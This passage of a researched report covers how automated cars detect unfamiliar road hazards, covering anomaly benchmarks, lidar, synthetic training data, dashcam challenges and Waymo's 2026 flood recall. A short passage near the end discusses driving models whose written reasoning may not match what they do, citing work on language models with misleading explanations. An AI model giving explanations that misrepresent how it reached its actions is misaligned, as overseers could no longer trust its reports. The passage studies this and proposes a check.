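Lost and Found has only clear weather. The obstacle track includes some snow and darkness, but Chan and colleagues left another 85 images of night scenes and extreme weather, such as snowstorms, out of their experiments because these images differ too much from the training images. In a snowstorm the whole scene is unfamiliar, so a high score may no longer single out the object in the road. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) introduced the ComsAmy benchmark to cover more varied weather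 and more complicated scenes.

Problems with the camera image can also distort the scores. Unlike in the mattress example, the scene itself may be ordinary. Leading detection methods show weaknesses under motion blur, dirt on the lens and bad weather, and even one faulty pixel, which an ageing sensor can develop, can noticeably change their results.

In 2026, researchers compared nine detectors on real and simulated driving images, to which they applied three artificial weather effects and four kinds of adversarial attack, meaning small changes designed to fool a network. Detectors that measure how far an image's features lie from familiar ones did best overall. Those that rebuild the image and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign of novelty were less consistent. Artificial weather is only a partial test, since real rain also changes reflections, leaves drops on the lens and makes other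 road users behave differently.

Some methods first check whether the whole image is unusual and adapt the network to the new conditions before looking for objects. Shoeb and colleagues report that one such method, ATTA, nearly doubles the processing time. ATTA's average precision on the obstacle track is 76.3%, well below that of the leading methods.

### What lidar can find without a name

Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark. Software can group lidar points into an object without identifying what it is, as in the earlier mattress example, but it usually has to estimate the road surface first and remove the points close to that surface.

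Finding objects by removing the road surface works well for something the size of a sofa. Nekrasov and colleagues warn that this removal is sensitive to the settings and often removes smaller objects too. Software that discards everything within 20 centimetres of the estimated surface will miss a plank, but if it discards only what is within five centimetres, it may treat a bump in the road as an obstacle.

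Objects are harder to detect at a distance. A lidar with beams a third of a degree apart leaves gaps of about 40 centimetres at seventy metres, so a mattress 25 centimetres high could fall between two beams. At twenty metres the gaps are under 12 centimetres and at least two beams would hit the mattress, but the car would reach it in less than a second.

Nekrasov and colleagues built the STU dataset to measure how well lidar methods find unexpected objects. They drove a car with a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras past objects such as a computer monitor on a quiet road. Of the 70 sequences with unknown objects, 68 were staged and two show objects the team came across on public roads. A typical object returned fewer than 50 points on average and was less than a metre high. The benchmark scores only objects within 50 metres.

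Lidar methods score much lower on this task than camera methods do, though the two are tested on different benchmarks. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) reports an AP of 27.5% for LIDO, which compares each lidar point with the features of known classes. The paper's own system adds images from eight cameras but strictly limits how far they can change each point's features. It raises AP to 35.7% and lowers FPR95 from 34.9% to 10.6%.

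That is a large improvement, but 10.6% still means about 10,500 false points in an average scan, and about 42 correct ones. About 97% of the false points are on the road surface. AP is low partly because fewer than one point in 2,000 belongs to an unknown object.

The cameras also seem to contribute less than the overall gain suggests. Retraining the lidar network for this dataset, without any images, had already raised AP to 30.0% and cut FPR95 to 12.9%. When Zhang and colleagues gave the finished system images from a different place on the same drive, its AP fell only to 35.0%. With the cameras blacked out, it stayed above 33%. These results are reassuring if a camera fails, but they suggest that much of the improvement came from the additional training rather than the images.

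These results probably understate how useful lidar is for driving. STU measures how well a method separates unknown objects from known ones, point by point, but a car that mistakes a chair for a bicycle can still avoid it. The car also needs only enough points to locate the chair. However, a planner that braked for every cluster of high-scoring points would again brake for false alarms.

### Manufactured novelty

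Real unknown objects are rare and dangerous to film, so most training relies on artificial ones. Mu and colleagues argue that pasting objects into images teaches a network to detect unusual textures instead of objects in the wrong place. A traffic cone or a bin has a familiar texture, but it is a hazard in the middle of a lane.

A method can do well on pasted objects and poorly on real ones. PEBAL trains on pasted objects and has an AP of 82.7% on Fishyscapes Static, where the test objects are also pasted, but its AP is 5.0% on the real images of the obstacle track. DenseHybrid also trains on artificial outliers, but its AP on the obstacle track is 87.1%.

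Mu and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut by moving objects already in Cityscapes images from the background onto the road. People then discarded images with obvious faults, such as floating objects, leaving more than 6,000. LARAD, trained on these and conventional pasted images, does very well on the anomaly track. Its result on the Fishyscapes version of Lost and Found is weaker, which Mu and colleagues attribute to its reliance on scene layout, because this makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles.

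Ilyas and colleagues used generative models instead of cutting and pasting objects into images. They asked ChatGPT to list objects that would be unusual in a street, then used an image generator to add them to real scenes. They used another model to check the results, because the generator sometimes added a car where they had asked for a penguin. The main training set had 10,702 images with 15,604 generated objects.

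One objection is that such data cover only what the designers or their chatbot come up with, and there is some evidence for this. Ilyas and colleagues trained their detectors on images with at most three artificial objects each. The detectors did much worse on the anomaly track, where a flock of sheep may fill the road, than on the obstacle track. By the more lenient of their measures, their best AP was 37.3% on the anomaly track and 87.5% on the obstacle track. The anomaly track's web images also have unusual viewpoints, so the number of objects may explain only part of the difference.

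Training only needs to teach a boundary between familiar things and everything else, so it does not need to include every object. The results on real boxes and pallets suggest that this can work. Ilyas and colleagues found that accurate labels for the artificial objects mattered more than how many there were or what they showed. If that holds more widely, leaving out mattresses may not be a serious problem.

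Benchmark results cannot fully resolve the objection, because researchers also chose most of the test objects. They tend to think of similar objects, such as a sleigh, whether they are placing them on a road for a test or pasting them into training images. The two objects that Nekrasov and colleagues found by chance are a better test, but two are far too few to resolve the objection.

Simulation can create unfamiliar events as well as unfamiliar objects. A world model is a generative model that predicts how a scene will develop, and Waymo's 2026 world model can produce rare events for training its driving software. In principle, these events can include movement, which is missing when objects are pasted into still images. The software could train on a mattress sliding off a lorry, and engineers could vary the speed, the weather and the gap to the next car. However, someone or something still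 has to choose the events, and the movement has to be realistic. If the simulated mattress stays rigid when a real one would fold and catch the wind, the software may learn the wrong response.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

Even a perfect anomaly score would not determine how a car should respond. The score measures unfamiliarity and, like surprise in Waymo's driver model, can be high for something harmless. Shoeb and colleagues contrast a strange roadside billboard with a pedestrian in an unfamiliar outfit, who may step into the road. They also note that a car should respond differently to an animal than to lost cargo, and that researchers have done little work on how planning software should use these scores.

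A car that relies on anomaly scores can also mistake a familiar object for a safe one. A child running out from between parked cars looks like the thousands of children in the training images, so a good anomaly detector should give her a low score. The car has to recognise the danger in some other way.

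## Telling dangerous from merely unfamiliar

A plastic bag and a concrete block in a car's lane can get equally high anomaly scores, because neither belongs to the classes that a network typically learns from street scenes. Driving over the bag does no harm, but the block could burst a tyre. The right response therefore depends on properties such as weight and hardness, which affect what would happen in a collision.

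Bringing an object of mass m up to a car's speed v takes energy of mv²/2. At 100 km/h, this is about 4 joules for a 10-gram bag and 7,700 joules for a 20-kilogram block. Even the block would slow a typical car by only about 1 km/h, but it is dangerous because most of the energy goes into one wheel or one part of the bodywork.

Drivers often have to act before they know which of the two it is. Let p be the probability that the object is solid, H the harm of hitting a solid object and B the harm that braking hard may cause. If hitting a bag is harmless and braking always prevents the collision, braking is the better choice when

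p × H > B, or p > B/H.

Suppose hitting a solid object is 50 times as bad as braking hard on an empty road. The driver should then brake if there is more than a 2% chance that the object ahead is solid. With a lorry close behind, braking might be ten times as bad, which raises the threshold to 20%. An anomaly score doesn't measure the chance that the object is solid, the harm from hitting it or the harm from braking.

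Movement can help drivers and automated cars estimate how likely an object is to be dangerous. A bag lifts and drifts in the wake of the car ahead, while a block stays where it is.

### Two hundred dashcam videos

The Challenge Of Out-Of-Label (COOOL) tests whether software can pick out hazards that standard driving datasets have no label for. It uses 200 dashcam videos in which students drew boxes round objects of interest in every frame (AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024, *COOOL*). The hazards include kangaroos, wild boars, smoke and plastic bags, but also ordinary cars and pedestrians. There are more than 100,000 boxes round vehicles and 40,000 round animals. Each animal gets a new box in every frame, so one that stays in view for ten seconds at 30 frames a second accounts for 300 boxes.

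At the moment the driver reacts, most videos show about three objects that could be hazards, and some show as many as 18. Software has to work out three things:

- when the driver began to react
- which objects are hazards
- what those hazards are.

The software receives the boxes along with the video, so it doesn't have to detect the objects itself. COOOL therefore tests a later step than the benchmarks for finding unknown objects do. The organisers also withheld all the labels, so teams had to rely on rules or on models trained on other data.

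The reaction score is the share of frames in which the software correctly states whether the driver has reacted yet. The score for locating hazards in a frame is

correct hazards / the larger of (actual hazards, predicted hazards).

If one of three objects is a hazard and the software marks all three, it scores a third. Naming is scored similarly, with a point only if the description contains the right label. The final score is the average of the three scores.

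### What the best entries did

Thirty-two teams entered. *Addressing Out-of-Label Hazard Detection in Dashcam Videos* (Duong and Gomez-Krämer, 2025) describes the winning entry, and *Zero-shot hazard identification in Autonomous Driving* (Picek, Čermák and Hanzl, 2024) describes the runner-up. The table gives results on the 92% of the data that the organisers held back for the final ranking. The winners published only combined scores, but their separate scores can be calculated from the results they list for partial entries and the 31% that Picek and colleagues found for an entry that always predicts no driver reaction.

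| Task | Organisers' baseline | Second place | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the driver's reaction | 58.4% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Locating the hazard | 22.1% | 57.0% | 58.7% |
| Naming the hazard | 0.9% | 16.2% | 30.5% |
| Average | 27.1% | 51.8% | 57.3% |

The reaction scores are less impressive than they look, because predicting that every driver had already reacted in the first frame would have scored 68.8%, better than the organisers' baseline.

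To detect the reaction, Picek and colleagues measured how far the image shifts between frames and how large the boxes are. When a driver brakes, the background moves past more slowly, and a hazard grows as the car approaches it. They then used a statistical method to look for the moment when these patterns changed. Duong and Gomez-Krämer looked for sudden changes in how the boxes moved and for unusual sounds, such as a shout or squealing brakes.

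The runner-up used unfamiliarity directly to locate hazards. A general image classifier labelled each object, and the software treated it as a hazard unless the label was on a short list of harmless classes, mainly vehicles. Marking every object as a hazard scored 35.5%. Excluding cars raised the score to 47.4%, excluding every class on the list raised it to 53.5%, and also ignoring objects that hardly moved across the image raised it to 57.0%.

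This works on COOOL because so many of its hazards are animals and debris, but it would be a poor definition of danger on the road. Cars and motorcycles are on the harmless list, even when a car runs a red light or a motorcycle swerves into the lane. Ignoring objects that barely move in the image is also risky, because an object on a collision course can stay in almost the same place in the driver's view while appearing larger.

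The classifiers' labels were sometimes absurd. One classifier labelled pedestrians as bulletproof vests. Another often labelled small or dark vehicles as tanks or clouds, so the team added both classes to the harmless list. These errors are another example of the closed-set problem, because the classifiers could only assign labels from their lists.

Duong and Gomez-Krämer combined several rough rules to judge how suspicious each object was. An object counted as more suspicious if it was near the centre of the image, moved differently from the car, was in the part of the image where traffic usually is, or appeared close to when the driver reacted. Large objects that stayed in view for a long time counted as less suspicious. The team had no labels to show which rules worked best, so they repeatedly added random noise to the weight of each rule and combined the resulting versions by vote.

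*Open-World Hazard Detection and Captioning for Autonomous Driving* (Hatami, Shoman and colleagues, 2025) estimated depth and marked out the road surface to focus on objects in or near the car's path. This comes closer to measuring danger, but the entry came fourth, with 49.0%. The ranking doesn't show which idea lowered the score, because the entries differed in all three tasks at once.

Nearly all of the winner's lead came from naming. The team's best single captioning model would have scored about 14% on this task, while all the models together scored 30.5%. Some of that gain probably came from fitting the answers to the scoring rule, which used only the first 35 characters of a description. For the competition, the team filled this space with the highest-scoring separate words and gave extra weight to things that do not belong on a street. They acknowledge that this makes the captions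 harder for people to read.

The runner-up's results suggest the same problem. Picek and colleagues asked a vision-language model called Molmo to describe each object. It scored 6.9% when it wrote a short sentence and 16.2% when it listed five likely labels for the same pictures. A low naming score can therefore mean that the model recognised an object but used a different word for it. Their prompt for labels also mentioned "various animals on the road", a useful hint in this dataset that a car would not get.

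A car doesn't need to name a hazard exactly. If it mistakes a wild boar for a large dog, it should still brake. Mistaking a concrete block for a bag is much worse, but COOOL's score treats the two errors alike.

### Writing a report of what went wrong

The second challenge asked for a written account of each incident. *2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of about 700 videos that combines COOOL with two other dashcam collections. Every COOOL video contains at least one hazard, but the new set also includes clips without any incident. This is an important improvement because videos that all contain hazards can't test whether software recognizes an ordinary drive as safe.

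Yokoi, Sasaki and Yamaguchi (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Incident Reports from Dashcam Videos*, came second of 29 teams on the open leaderboard. They first tried giving whole videos to a vision-language model, but this was expensive and the model often overlooked the critical event. Their final system works in stages:

1. A vision-language model describes every tenth frame, or three frames for each second of video.
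2. A language model reads these descriptions and picks the frame where the incident seems to happen.
3. A vision-language model examines frames from before and after that point, up to four seconds either side in some settings, and writes the report.
4. Another language model merges several versions of the report into one.

The system scored 0.150 and the leading entry 0.152. Each score averages three measures of how closely a report matches descriptions written in advance, so 0.150 does not mean that 15% of the reports were right. The organisers considered such measures insufficient and planned for experts to rank the best entries. When three people compared Yokoi and colleagues' own versions without knowing which was which, the two best did not differ significantly, even though the gap between their automatic scores was larger than the gap between first and second place.

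Most of the example reports were accurate, but some confused left with right. That is a minor flaw in an incident report, but in a car it could turn a swerve away from a cyclist into a swerve towards one. The system also took a few minutes on eight data-centre processors to analyse each video, while the clips last from a few seconds to several tens of seconds. It is a tool for sorting through recordings afterwards, and its results are little guide to what a car could do in time.

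### The human driver in the recordings

COOOL's videos record what a real driver did. The challenge requires software to detect that the driver reacted, largely from how the car moved. Software could do this perfectly without identifying what the driver was reacting to, so the challenge doesn't use the videos to compare how people and software judge hazards.

Some entries also use the driver's behaviour to find the hazard. Duong and Gomez-Krämer gave more weight to objects that appeared around the time the driver reacted. Yokoi and colleagues gave their model a map of where a driver was looking in each frame. Both methods are sensible for analysing recordings, but a driverless car has no driver whose braking or gaze could help it find a hazard.

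An accuracy of about 80% in both the MIT experiments and the COOOL entries doesn't show whether people or models are better. People in the MIT experiments saw only a very short clip that ended before the driver responded, while the COOOL entries could analyse a whole recording, including the outcome. In a fair comparison, people and a model would watch the same clip, ending before the driver responds, and then answer the same question.

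The recorded driver's reactions are also an imperfect guide to danger. A driver who brakes hard for a plastic bag has reacted to something harmless, and one who brakes late for a boar may have noticed it late. A model that correctly judged the bag to be safe could lose marks in COOOL if the students had labelled the bag a hazard. To test judgements of danger, the labels would have to reflect the harm a collision would have caused, as well as how one driver reacted.

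### Judging harm by position

*Detecting What Matters* (Taha, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a car should classify objects as harmful or harmless instead of by type. In one example, a conventional detector mistakes a heavy metal object in the lane for rubbish, so the car drives into it.

The researchers acknowledge that harm depends on an object's nature, its position and the path of the car. As a first step, however, they use only position and path. They define a danger zone in front of the car, about as wide as a lane, which turns with the steering wheel and has a length of

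2 × speed in metres per second + a minimum safe distance.

An object counts as harmful if enough of its base lies inside the zone. The same object can therefore change category with the car's speed. In one example, the detector labels an object harmful when the car is travelling at 6.6 metres per second, but harmless when the car is closer and travelling at only 1.4 metres per second.

The detector combines a camera image with lidar data and the car's speed and steering angle. It isn't given the zone, so it has to learn the rule from labelled examples. Taha and colleagues trained it on nearly 34,000 samples from CARLA, a driving simulator, then tested it on scenes that also contained 11 types of object missing from the training data, such as a barrel, a hay bale, a shopping bag and a cardboard box.

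They scored the detector with average precision, counting a detection as correct if it was close enough to the real object and had the right label. For harmful objects, the score was 0.74 on familiar types and 0.71 on new ones, so novelty made little difference. Both scores leave out boxes the detector drew where there was no object. Counting all of those boxes as errors on new objects lowers the second score to 0.65. This lower score is more relevant to driving, because a car might brake for an object that isn't there.

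The result is good evidence that a detector can find an object and tell that it is in the car's path without having learned its type, and so that a machine can have a basis for responding without examples. However, the researchers tested this only in simulation, with objects they chose. The most common error was labeling an object harmful one or two frames (up to 0.6 seconds) too early, which is usually the safer mistake.

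However, the method does not distinguish harmless objects from dangerous ones, because a shopping bag and a barrel in the same place get the same label. It is also unclear why a network should learn the rule, since software could calculate the zone exactly and check whether a detected object lies inside it.

A motorway would also need a longer zone, because the zone's length grows in proportion to speed while braking distance grows with the square of speed. With half a second of delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, as in the earlier mattress example, a car needs more room to stop than 2 × speed once it exceeds about 76 km/h. At 100 km/h the car needs 69 metres, while the zone is 56 metres long plus the minimum distance. The formula may still suit the simulated streets for which the researchers tuned it.

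The second weakness is that the zone doesn't account for where objects are going. Elaine Herzberg reached the edge of the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact, too late for the car to stop within Uber's braking limits. This rule would have labelled her harmless until then. A forecast of her path would have shown more than two seconds earlier that she would enter the lane. Taha and colleagues plan to develop better measures of harm, and the object's movement seems the most urgent addition.

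### Familiar parts, unusual combination

Some scenes confuse a car even though it recognises everything in them. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) starts from two problems reported in Tesla cars. In one, a truck was carrying switched-off traffic lights, and the car's display showed a stream of traffic lights coming towards the car. In the other, a car braked for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard.

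The detections were arguably correct, because the objects really were traffic lights and a stop sign. The researchers call this kind of scene a semantic anomaly, an unusual combination of individually familiar things that misleads the system as a whole. A per-pixel anomaly score may stay low everywhere, because no part of the image is new.

One approach is to describe the scene in words and ask a language model whether anything in it could confuse the car. Twice a second, an object detector compares the image with a long list of phrases that pair an object with a context, such as "near the road". The matching phrases go into a prompt with a few worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. The model learned from general text that trucks carry cargo and that cargo does not direct traffic.

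The language model's judgment depends on that description. If the detector reports a truck and a traffic light but not that the light is on the truck, the model receives a description that could fit an ordinary junction. Engineers also have to write the list of phrases in advance, so the description may leave out a relationship they did not think of.

The team built 69 test scenes in the driving simulator CARLA. Twenty were ordinary encounters with stop signs or traffic lights, 34 recreated the billboard and truck problems, and 15 placed something strange in the next lane, such as an elephant, a boat or an aeroplane. The simulated car obeyed any sign or signal its detector found. In every unusual scene, it stopped somewhere unsafe, such as in the middle of a junction or on a freeway.

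A stop sign on a billboard is dangerous only if the car reacts to it. If the car made an emergency stop in response to the monitor's alarm, it would do what the monitor was supposed to prevent. The monitor therefore has to identify which detection to ignore, as well as report that something is odd.

*Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues, 2025) reports error rates on this set of simulated scenes for GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, and for a method that compares objects with those in earlier, safe drives. The table shows the shares of unusual and of ordinary frames that each flagged.

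| Scene | GPT-4o, unusual frames | GPT-4o, ordinary frames | Comparison method, unusual frames | Comparison method, ordinary frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights on a truck | 30% | 6% | 54% | 17% |
| Stop sign on a billboard | 12% | 3% | 17% | 11% |
| Strange objects | 62% | 8% | 37% | 18% |
| All scenes | 33% | 3% | 44% | 17% |

GPT-4o did best with strange objects, where novelty alone is a clue. It missed most of the frames that required understanding how familiar things were related, although that was the reason for using a language model. Ronecker and colleagues suggest that the few examples in the prompt may not have made clear what counted as an anomaly, and that simulated images may differ too much from real ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and far more capable models have appeared since, so these results from one model and one prompt do not establish a lasting limit.

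The comparison method divides an image into small patches and uses a general vision network to turn each patch into a list of numbers. Averaging over the patches that belong to one object gives a description of that object. Its anomaly score is

anomaly score = −(highest similarity to anything in the stored drives).

The similarity between two lists of numbers is 1 if they have exactly the same proportions, and lower the more their proportions differ. A sedan gets a low unfamiliarity score because it resembles many stored sedans, while a robot gets a high score because it resembles nothing stored.

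Ronecker and colleagues consider this method comparable to GPT-4o because it scores slightly higher on a measure that combines missed anomalies with false alarms. That conclusion depends on how much false alarms matter. At two frames a second, a car checks 7,200 frames an hour. If ordinary driving produced the same error rates, GPT-4o would flag 216 of those frames and the comparison method more than 1,200. Many of the flagged frames would be consecutive views of the same scene, so there would be fewer separate alarms, but still far too many to brake for.

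The method also tends to react to novelty instead of meaning. When a Tesla Cybertruck carried the traffic lights, an earlier version that scored each patch separately flagged part of the truck, because no Cybertruck appeared in the stored drives. The alarm was correct by coincidence, since an ordinary truck with the same cargo might not have triggered it.

People's sense of what is confusing doesn't always predict what will make a machine fail. Elhafsi and colleagues ran a second experiment with a robot that had learned to handle objects directly from examples. The language model's warnings still matched what people would expect to cause trouble, but the robot often failed in erratic ways that nobody would have predicted. An end-to-end driving network could fail in the same way, and a monitor based on common sense would then give no warning.

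### Can general training replace a driver's everyday knowledge?

Vision-language models could in principle give a car some of the knowledge from outside driving that people seem to use. *Towards a Multi-Agent Vision-Language System for Zero-Shot Novel Hazardous Object Detection* (Shriram, Perisetla and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea by combining a model that reasons about a scene with a detector that can look for objects it never trained on.

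GPT-4o's results with elephants and boats are some evidence that it works, since nobody had trained the model to find them on roads. Seoul National University's *Sangmin Hong won the 1st place in the Zero-Shot Accident Anticipation Challenge* (2026) describes another example, the winning method in a 2026 competition to predict accidents from driving videos. The method combines general video models with descriptions of each scene and tracks how the risk develops, without any training on labelled accidents. The contest was specifically for methods of this kind, so winning it doesn't show that general knowledge is as good as training on accidents.

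There is also evidence that general training is not enough. *WaymoQA* (2025) tests models that handle both images and text by asking them about driving scenes shown from several camera views. It reports that existing models did worse in safety-critical scenes than in normal ones, and that further training on its questions improved them significantly. The models may have lacked some of the knowledge these scenes require, or they may have had it and not applied it.

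Lack of knowledge is only one of several possible causes of a poor answer. The model may also be unable to make out the object. COOOL contains more than 10,000 boxes smaller than 50 by 50 pixels, and *Vision and Language* (2026) notes that many hazards are that small or indistinct when the driver begins to react. With the camera from the earlier example, a mattress seventy metres away is about 48 pixels wide and only 6 high, so a model may fail to recognise it even if it can accurately describe how mattresses behave.

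It may also describe things that aren't there, which researchers call hallucination. An invented pedestrian could make a car brake hard in front of a lorry. Some teams add rules to catch inconsistent answers. In a 2026 competition that used the 2COOOL videos, teams had to answer questions about the weather, the point of impact and what could have prevented each incident. Samsung Research's *Samsung R&D Institute Ukraine's Visual Intelligence Team at CVPR 2026* describes an entry that used large vision-language models and required their answers to be consistent. Such rules can catch a reported collision between two cars in a scene with only one, but they would miss an invented hazard that fits the rest of the scene.

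Ronecker and colleagues also report that such models take several seconds to respond, so an answer about the falling mattress would probably come too late, as advice from remote staff would. A smaller model or a faster computer can shorten the wait, but until the answer arrives, the car needs a first response from another part of the system.

Newer systems build the reasoning into the driving model. Wang, Li and Zhao (2026), in *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety*, review vision-language-action models, which both interpret the scene and choose the car's actions. One example they cite is Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 (2025), designed to connect reasoning with the prediction of the car's path in rare situations. Some models write out their reasoning before they act, which Wang and colleagues consider a possible safeguard because it can help keep decisions in line with traffic rules.

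The safeguard works only if the reasoning determines what the car does. A model could write "plastic bag, safe to continue" and brake anyway, or give a sensible explanation for a path it chose on other grounds. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper on language models whose written explanations misrepresent how they reached their answers. Researchers could check a driving model by changing "plastic bag" to "concrete block" in its reasoning and seeing whether the planned path changes.

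## The flooded road in San Antonio, 2026

A car can identify a danger correctly and still drive into it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the form a manufacturer uses to notify the regulator of a defect, Waymo said the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed".

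The flood then swept the car into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Nobody was hurt. KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026) reports that the city's airport had 4.42 inches (11 centimetres) of rain that day. Another empty Waymo car had been stranded in floodwater elsewhere in the city earlier in April, but Waymo's chronology in the recall report starts on 20 April and omits it.

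### What the recall report establishes

Waymo describes the defect as follows: on higher-speed roads, its cars may slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that may be impassable. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. That figure counts cars running the affected software, not cars that had driven into water. No one had to take a car to a garage, because Waymo owns the whole fleet and had already changed how it operated.

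The car managed detection, the first of the three steps in responding to a hazard, but it is harder to tell whether the second or the third went wrong. "Potentially untraversable" could mean that the software put the chance of danger at 5%, in which case it misjudged the water, or at 95%, in which case the mistake was to keep going. Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank, and the report doesn't mention whether the car asked remote staff for advice.

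Some evidence suggests that the software had a rule for stopping at water. In early May, a Waymo car blocked a street in Austin, apparently because of water on the road, while people in the next lane drove through without trouble, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. The defect also concerns only higher-speed roads. Perhaps the software needed more evidence before stopping there, since a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind. This is a guess, and other designs could produce the same behaviour.

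Slowing down was a poor compromise because floodwater can carry off a slow car as easily as a fast one. Slowing helps in a flood only if the car uses the extra time to check the road again and stop. With a concrete block, slowing helps even if the car still hits it, because halving the speed cuts the energy of the impact by three quarters.

### Why a few centimetres matter

A car floats once it displaces its own weight in water. Suppose a car weighs 2,000 kilograms, is 4.7 metres long and 1.9 metres wide, and has a flat, watertight underside 15 centimetres above the road. Each centimetre of water above that level supports about 89 kilograms, so the car floats when the water is about 37 centimetres deep.

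Moving water can push the car away before then, because the tyres lose grip as the water takes more of the weight. If the current hits the side of the car, it starts to slide when

½ × ρ × C × A × v² > μ × (weight − buoyancy).

The left side is the force of the current, where ρ is the density of water, C depends on the car's shape, A is the area of its side below the water and v is the speed of the current. The right side is the tyres' grip, and μ measures how well they hold the road. With C = 1 and μ = 0.5, this car starts to slide at the following speeds:

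| Depth of water | Speed of current that moves the car |
|---|---|
| 25 cm | 4.8 m/s |
| 30 cm | 3.0 m/s |
| 35 cm | 1.5 m/s |

These figures are rough, since real cars let water in and the current also pushes on their wheels. But they show that ten more centimetres of water can let a current carry away a car that could otherwise withstand it, so a report of "water on the road" is not enough to act on.

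### Why cameras and lidar struggle to measure it

The car needs this information well before it reaches the water. At 40 mph, it needs about 62 metres to stop, assuming half a second of delay and gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared.

From that distance, a camera sees calm water at a very low angle, so the surface mostly reflects the sky and whatever stands behind the water. Waymo (2022) lists reflections from wet roads among the ways weather can affect its system, along with rain and mist that alter sensor data. Muddy water also looks much the same whether it is ten centimetres or a metre deep.

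Lidar has trouble with the same low angle. A pulse from a sensor two metres above the road hits water 60 metres away at an angle of about two degrees. By the standard equations for reflection, a calm surface reflects about four fifths of that light away from the car. The rest enters the water, and any light that returns from the road has to cross the surface again at the same low angle. Less than 5% would survive both crossings, even if the water were perfectly clear. Mud or ripples may send some light back from the surface, but that gives the height of the water, not its depth. Lidar can therefore detect a flood more easily than it can measure the depth, because a patch of road with missing lidar points can be a clue that water is there.

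The speed of the current is also hard to measure. Radar measures how fast something moves towards or away from the sensor, but a creek that has spilled over a road often flows across the car's path. Cameras could track floating branches, if there are any. Neither these sensors nor the human eye can detect whether the road under muddy water has washed away.

A detailed map could give an automated car an advantage over a person. Suppose the map includes the height of the road, which slopes down by two centimetres per metre to its lowest point. If the water's edge is 15 metres before that point, the water at that point is about 30 centimetres deep, and misplacing the edge by a metre changes the estimated depth by only two centimetres. This calculation assumes the road is still intact and the water has stopped rising. Waymo's recall report does not mention any such method.

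### Keeping the cars away from floods

On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they may drive, as an interim remedy. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the times and places with a raised risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. These restrictions did not improve a car's ability to judge a flood if it still met one.

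Waymo was already discussing the idea of staying off dangerous roads years before the San Antonio incident. A post by Waymo (2019) opens with a father-in-law who used to ask his children how to drive on ice, and they would all reply, "We don't!" Futurism's *Christmas Break* reports that Waymo paused its Bay Area service over a flash flood warning in December 2025, so weather alerts were also affecting its operations before the incident.

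This kind of restriction suits floods better than fallen mattresses, because forecasters can often predict heavy rain and engineers can mark low-lying roads on a map. But it depends on the warning coming before the flood. On 20 May, a month after the interim remedy, storms flooded streets in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued an alert. An empty Waymo car got stuck there, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo said the car "encountered a flooded road and stopped", as quoted by EVwire, which leaves unclear whether its software stopped it or it could no longer move. Waymo did not answer when The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) asked how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main.

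One of the newspaper's own videographers, Rachael Knudsen, was riding in another Waymo car during the storm. It got stuck three times and turned a 20-minute journey into two and a half hours:

- The car tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park, where a customer service agent had to reverse it out.
- About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and sat there for five to ten minutes before getting out by itself.
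- Under a bridge, it took the right-hand lane and got stuck, while cars in the left-hand lane, where the water was shallower, were getting through more easily. An agent reversed it out again.

The second of these may have been a different failure from the one in San Antonio. If the car entered at normal speed, it may not have detected the water, or may have judged it harmless. The first casts doubt on pulling over as a safe fallback, since doing so took the car into the water. This is one passenger's account, and some of it would be hard to judge from inside the car. For instance, Waymo says its remote staff advise its cars but don't drive them, and a passenger would have trouble telling the difference.

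Waymo had restricted when and where its cars drove. The restriction relied partly on advance warning, and it failed in Atlanta. The Next Web presented the incident as the failure of a "software patch", which gives the wrong impression of what Waymo had changed.

Waymo then stopped its service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and kept its San Antonio service closed. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, told Transport Topics that the pause was right in the short term, but a taxi service must eventually work in bad weather because people still need to travel in it. He expected Waymo to need more data on floods, probably from a lot of driving, some of it with a person at the wheel. Such data would be slow to collect because the most informative floods are too dangerous to drive into.

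### The missing final remedy

In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo was still developing the final remedy and required the company to describe it in an amended report. No such report appears to be public. For a later recall over freeway construction zones, Waymo did describe software changes to how its cars recognise the zones and slow down.

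Waymo began carrying passengers in San Antonio again in September, after software changes that included faster responses to weather alerts, better detection of floodwater and adjustments to how the cars navigate around it, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). It opened the service to everyone in the city in October, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026). Better detection would help if it meant seeing the water earlier or estimating its depth, but detection alone would not have prevented the April failure, because that car had already detected the flood. Waymo has released too little detail to tell how much the update changed what a car does after it detects one.

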